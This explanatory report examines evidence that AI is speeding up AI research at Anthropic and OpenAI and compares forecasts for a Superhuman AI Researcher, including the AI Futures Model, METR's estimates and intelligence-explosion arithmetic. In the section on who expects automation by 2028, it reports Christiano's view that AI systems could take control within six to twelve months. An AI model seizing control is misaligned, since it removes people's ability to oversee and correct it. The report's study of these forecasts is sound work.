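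That small fraction is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. A decision about which project to pursue may fill a paragraph, while the code to carry it out fills thousands of lines. Planning also takes up little of a human researcher's day. A model could therefore make all the important decisions while spending few of its tokens on them. OpenAI's statement that people still make those decisions is better evidence.

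OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as measures like this one.

### Faster engineering or better ideas

Both companies' figures are consistent with people supplying nearly all the ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic said its acceleration was concentrated in engineering execution, not research judgement. Six months later, METR still understood that AI could not make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon.

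Faster engineering can improve the results of research without improving anyone's ideas, because a laboratory that tests more ideas finds more good ones. But if people were already good at choosing which ideas to test, the number of good ideas found grows more slowly than the number tested. The experiments that Anthropic's researchers used to skip were presumably the ones they thought least likely to be worth a day or two of work. A reader of Kwa's note made a similar point about product development, saying that faster coding lets a team test more ideas with less effort, but the share of good ones stays about the same.

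AI may also be contributing ideas in ways that none of these measures would detect. A researcher who asks a model why an experiment failed, then follows its suggestion for the next one, has taken part of an idea from AI. This would appear in OpenAI's figures as technical help or analysis, and in Anthropic's index only through the better model that eventually resulted. A labour uplift near 10 would be hard to reach without a lot of such help, but it would not prove that AI had good research taste, since AI could also save researchers time on reading, plotting results and writing reports.

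A company could distinguish faster engineering from better ideas by recording who proposed each experiment and whether it succeeded. If AI were only speeding up the engineering, the number of experiments would rise while the share that succeeded stayed level or fell. If AI's ideas were improving, its proposals would succeed more often than people's in the same area and with the same computing power. Zou and colleagues' test on a product recommendation system came close to this comparison. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published one for its main models.

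If engineering has produced most of the acceleration so far, the pace of progress began to rise before AI could do original research by itself, as Christiano predicted. A later improvement in research taste would then add to an acceleration already under way. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered a shortage of good ideas.

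## How soon do forecasting models expect fully automated research?

AI has so far helped mostly with engineering, so forecasting fully automated research requires estimating when AI will do all the coding and how much longer it will need to develop research taste. The AI Futures Model, a simulation that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, forecasts the two separately. In November 2026, the same forecasters concluded that AI was already speeding up research far more than their model had predicted.

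### Coding first, then taste

The model has three stages. In the first, effective compute grows and AI takes over a rising share of coding tasks until the company has an Automated Coder. To estimate how much effective compute that takes, the December version extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the length its forecasters thought an Automated Coder would need.

The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. This stage is short if automated coding greatly speeds up research, or if AI's research taste is already good when the stage begins and improves quickly. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help until it nears the limits of intelligence.

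The same equations apply throughout. Thomas Kwa of METR summarised them in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ research effort / S^β

Throughput is how fast the company runs experiments, which depends on coding labour and computing power. S is software efficiency, and β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as S rises. In the model, doubling the value of each experiment has the same effect as running twice as many.

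In this model, AI's taste improves steadily with effective compute, so the model can't show whether the ability itself will jump. Any abrupt change in its forecasts is in AI's usefulness or the pace of progress.

### Taste as value per experiment

The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and assumes that the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Between the two, each standard deviation above the median multiplies that value by about 1.5.

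AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of the result. If the researchers' standing follows a bell curve, these rules give the following figures:

| AI's taste is better than | Value of each experiment AI chooses | Company's average, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 16% of researchers | 0.7× | 1.02× |
| 50% | 1× | 1.1× |
| 84% | 1.5× | 1.5× |
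| 98% | 2.3× | 2.1× |
| 99.9% | 3.7× | 3.4× |

The first four rows are one standard deviation apart, but each step adds more value than the last. An AI with the taste of a median researcher raises the value of the company's choices by only about 12%, while one that matches the best more than triples it. So if taste improves steadily, the value of those choices rises slowly at first and faster later.

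Kwa questioned the simple average, arguing that the best researchers set directions that everyone else follows and so matter more than their share of the headcount. If he is right, AI would add even less until it surpassed those few people, and its usefulness would then rise more suddenly than the table shows. Eli Lifland and his colleagues had meant to replace the average but ran out of time.

The forecasters have tested the exponential rule once, by asking 12 people how much more value better researchers get from their experiments. The typical answers implied that each standard deviation of ability adds about the same percentage of value near the top of the human range as across its whole upper half. This is weak evidence that the rule holds for human researchers, and there is no evidence to check it against above the human range. The rule implies that an AI nine standard deviations above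 the median researcher would choose experiments 50 times as valuable, and Kwa had "no idea" whether that was possible.

Another reader objected to treating taste as a general ability. On this view, taste is a set of rules of thumb learned from experiments, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. Reading every textbook would then give an AI only a one-time gain, and it would need a steady supply of new results just to maintain its taste.

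The forecasters estimated how fast AI's research taste improves from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues cited more direct evidence from P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results showed Claude Opus 5 matching expert researchers' taste on tasks with a checkable answer. But Opus 5 scored near chance when choosing between safety proposals in *TASTE*. The forecasting model represents taste with a single number, which can't be right for both kinds of task.

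### When better taste feeds on itself

Better taste makes software more efficient, which improves AI's taste further. The model's forecasters call this loop a "taste-only singularity" if it speeds up without any improvement in coding or any extra chips.

Whether this feedback loop speeds up depends on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's median settings from December 2025, each doubling of software efficiency means that staying at the same pace takes 24% more research effort, but it improves AI's taste only enough to supply 19% more. As a result, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes about 20% longer than the one before. These settings are uncertain, and in 38% of his simulations the doublings got shorter.

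Small changes in the settings greatly affect the result. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate of AI taste's rate of improvement by about a tenth, and his estimate of the best researchers' advantage from 3.7 to 4. His colleagues Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo chose higher rates of improvement. The table applies the December formula to each person's settings, with the difficulty of finding ideas held at Lifland's December value.

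| Settings | Extra effort needed after each doubling of efficiency | Extra effort that better taste supplies | Length of each doubling of AI's contribution, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 24% | 19% | 1.21× |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 24% | 22% | 1.07× |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 24% | 28% | 0.92× |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 24% | 30% | 0.89× |

Three colleagues who have seen the same evidence therefore disagree about whether the loop slows down or accelerates, and none of them has a measurement precise enough to settle the question.

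Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reduces the same question to one number, r. This is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research work. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one did, so the time it takes is multiplied by

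2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35× | 6 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 1× | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79× | 6 months | 2.4 months |

Above r = 1, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, centred on 1.2, so their central estimate is just above 1, but the range includes values well below and well above it. Lifland's December settings for taste correspond to an r of about 0.8. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 2. Its forecasters derived this speedup crudely from their guess about how long it would take to get from automated coding to automated research.

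Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on how quickly developers have learned to reach the same performance with less computation, then raise their estimate because better algorithms also make new abilities possible. This approach has the advantage of starting from measured data, but it converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers, and many mediocre researchers are a poor substitute for one who knows which experiments to run. Lifland and his colleagues consider that kind of judgment, which they call taste, a more natural unit.

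### The limit on experiments

The main objection to an r above 1 is that faster labour doesn't shorten the wait for experiments, as in the sparse-attention example. Eth and Davidson (2025) consider this objection in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, along with the objection that training a new model from scratch takes months. They conclude that workarounds could still allow a runaway loop.

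The AI Futures Model includes the first limit, but its forecasters are very unsure how tight it is. They estimated that with unlimited coding labour and today's chips, research would go between 2 and 201 times as fast as normal (their 90% range). If the true figure is 2, automated coding can barely start an intelligence explosion. Even if it is 20, the model's formula implies that a hundred times as much coding labour would only slightly more than double experiment throughput, because large numbers of programmers get in each other's way and chips are still scarce.

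Better taste gets around part of this limit, and Kwa adds that a superhuman researcher might find ways to run each experiment with less compute. The model's estimates come from asking what human researchers would do with far more labour or chips, but people have never had to be as sparing with experiments as a company with a million AI researchers would. Some questions about large models may still be impossible to answer with small experiments, and if small trials mislead, good taste will include knowing when to run a large one.

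The delay for training is easier to establish. Until August 2026, companies in the AI Futures Model benefited from a better algorithm as soon as they found it. Lifland and his colleagues then added the time needed to train a new model with it, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. Halstead still worried about other delays that no one had thought to include, so in a quarter of his simulations he required at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything.

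The limit on experiments has less effect on when AI will automate research than on what happens afterwards. Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) gives labour a weight of only 12% to 35% and computing power the rest, so ten times as much labour increases research output by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2.2. Yet changing the weight hardly moved the forecast date, because both inputs were growing fast. In an intelligence explosion without extra chips, only labour grows, so the weight matters much more.

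### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI contributed a 1.7-fold acceleration, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the forecast chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4%, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the group's.

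They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that employees report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
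| Extend the growing amount of uplift that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if a software intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The two dates in the first row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings. The dates in the fourth row depend on whether AI was already speeding up research a year earlier. If it wasn't, the same speedup must have appeared more recently, so it is growing faster and the date is July.

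The methods in the table share many of their sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Several start from METR's estimate, and two of the others use figures from Anthropic or its employees. Self-reports may be too high, as they were in METR's 2025 trial. But most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

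The February 2027 date needs the most caution. Filtering runs the model many times with different settings and discards the runs that don't match what happened, which here is nearly all of them. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, so it had little left to learn. When Lifland and his colleagues also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than the rise in most of the surviving runs.

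When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, that is also a reason to doubt the model. If its equations are wrong, its fastest runs may match the acceleration by accident and be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and his colleagues looked for the error in both the model's settings and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

Overall, they think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In these forecasts, research ability improves fairly smoothly, but the world would have about a year of warning.

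### Forecasts that moved both ways

Only a year before, the same group had been moving its dates later. The table gives the date by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each thought there was an even chance of fully automated coding.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

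The first row is for a slightly more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder", so December's move to later dates was a little larger than it appears. By November 2026, both expected fully automated research, including the coding, in 2027.

The December change came mostly from rebuilding the model. With Lifland's median settings, the rebuild moved the forecast for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and contained a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up.

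Fixing those mistakes was right, but it made this part of the forecast worse, because the mistakes were part of the reason the old model had been closer to the truth. With Lifland's December settings, the model estimated that AI was speeding up software research by only about 10%. Eleven months later, METR's estimate implied that AI was speeding up all of Anthropic's progress by 70%.

Better results on coding tasks brought the dates forward again in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one year.

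Dates based on time horizons are very sensitive to modeling choices. Kwa found that one setting in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026, the group therefore added two other methods, which extrapolate trends in AI companies' revenue and in how much AI speeds up programmers (coding uplift).

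The uplift method is simple enough to do by hand. Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months, which gives

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. Anthropic's employee surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. If current uplift were instead only 1.04, the lowest figure Kokotajlo considered plausible, the same five-month doubling time would put it in about April 2030.

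The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. But he had guessed the settings for all three, and the group acknowledged that wanting to confirm their existing views might have influenced their choices.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August 2026, AI's effect on research speed was the furthest or nearly furthest behind schedule of the measures. By November it was ahead of schedule, which shows how much a forecast can depend on a quantity that nobody can measure well.

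### Who else expects it by 2028

OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is later than most of the dates in the November update. A target is a different kind of evidence from a forecast. A company may set one to motivate staff or attract investors, but may also base it on results that outsiders haven't seen.

The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes similar changes by others. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who had argued for a gradual arrival, predicts very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months. These forecasts are for different events, and automated research could come well before superintelligence.

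Many of the forecasts also assume that nobody chooses to slow AI development. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier dates are harder to interpret because some forecasters were already assuming this pace, even though they wrote in their published notes that they were allowing for slowdowns. METR's simpler model also assumes no deliberate slowdown. A pause that delayed a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2030 would therefore not prove these forecasts wrong.

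### The record so far

Forecasters have recently been too cautious. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better, but their predictions were also too low.

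Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months, or one to three times the predicted period, would have worked well. If the same rule held for the March 2028 target that OpenAI set in October 2025, automated research might arrive between March 2028 and about the start of 2033. This range is speculative because the rule comes from short-range predictions.

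Experts were also cautious about faster research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters to imagine that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. In that scenario, the median expert gave only a 20.5% chance that AI progress would speed up threefold, and the median superforecaster gave 18%. These forecasts haven't been proved wrong, since a threefold speedup is at the top of what METR now considers plausible for Anthropic. But they show that many informed people thought AI could do good research without greatly changing the pace of progress.

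Older forecasts have a mixed record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s, which now looks very good. Hans Moravec had used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict 2010. Cotra's more elaborate model gave 2050 when it was published in 2020, and Davidson's later model gave 2040. With newer data on chips and algorithms, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. In a 2023 survey, AI academics predicted either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined human-level AI.

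A run of underestimates doesn't mean the next forecast will also be too low, because a group that has just been badly surprised can easily overcorrect. In December the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and the following November it moved them much earlier, each time after finding that it had misjudged how much AI speeds up research.

### The case for later dates

The best argument for a date after 2027 starts with the thin evidence for the latest change. METR studied one company and said it would not be surprised if the acceleration were only 1.3×. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.2×, close to what the AI Futures Project had already assumed for May. The measured gains may also be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, but a Superhuman AI Researcher must match the best people at choosing which questions to ask.

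Some of the recent speed-up may also be temporary. A reader of the December forecast pointed out that scores on the ECI began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024, well before AI could have helped researchers much. Companies were then expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, estimated in October 2025 that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning had at most doubled the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million, which no one could afford. On this view, progress should slow once companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning cheaply.

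In December 2025, this persuaded Kokotajlo that a slowdown within two years was more likely than not. Progress instead sped up in the first of those years. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but the acceleration could still reflect a temporary gain from using a larger share of that compute for reinforcement learning.

METR's simpler model shows how late the date might be if the underlying trends don't accelerate. It has eight settings, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out research taste and any sudden gain from finishing the automation of coding. In this model, AI never does quite all the work, and people remain the bottleneck on the rest. It still predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in 2032. The date moves past 2036 only if ability converts slowly into automation and returns to research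 also diminish rapidly.

That forecast dates from February 2026 and already looks slow. The model uses Amdahl's law, so Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold uplift at Anthropic would mean that AI was doing 90% of the work by October 2026. With mid-range settings, the model doesn't reach 90% until about the start of 2029. Either the uplift is much smaller than Cotra thinks or the 2032 forecast is too late. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and put little weight on the exact date.

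Leaving out research taste could also make the model's forecast too late or too early. Superhuman taste could make progress much faster than the model allows, a possibility noted in its description. But if taste on problems without a score improves more slowly than coding does, the last few per cent of the work could take longer to automate than the model's smooth curve implies.

Mowshowitz takes a position in between. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, which he says added little to what the companies had already been saying. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed development.

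Anthropic made an aggressive forecast that "powerful AI", a system far more capable than an automated researcher needs to be, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to state that forecast precisely enough to test and argues that it probably won't come true. Even if it doesn't, automated research could still arrive later in 2027.
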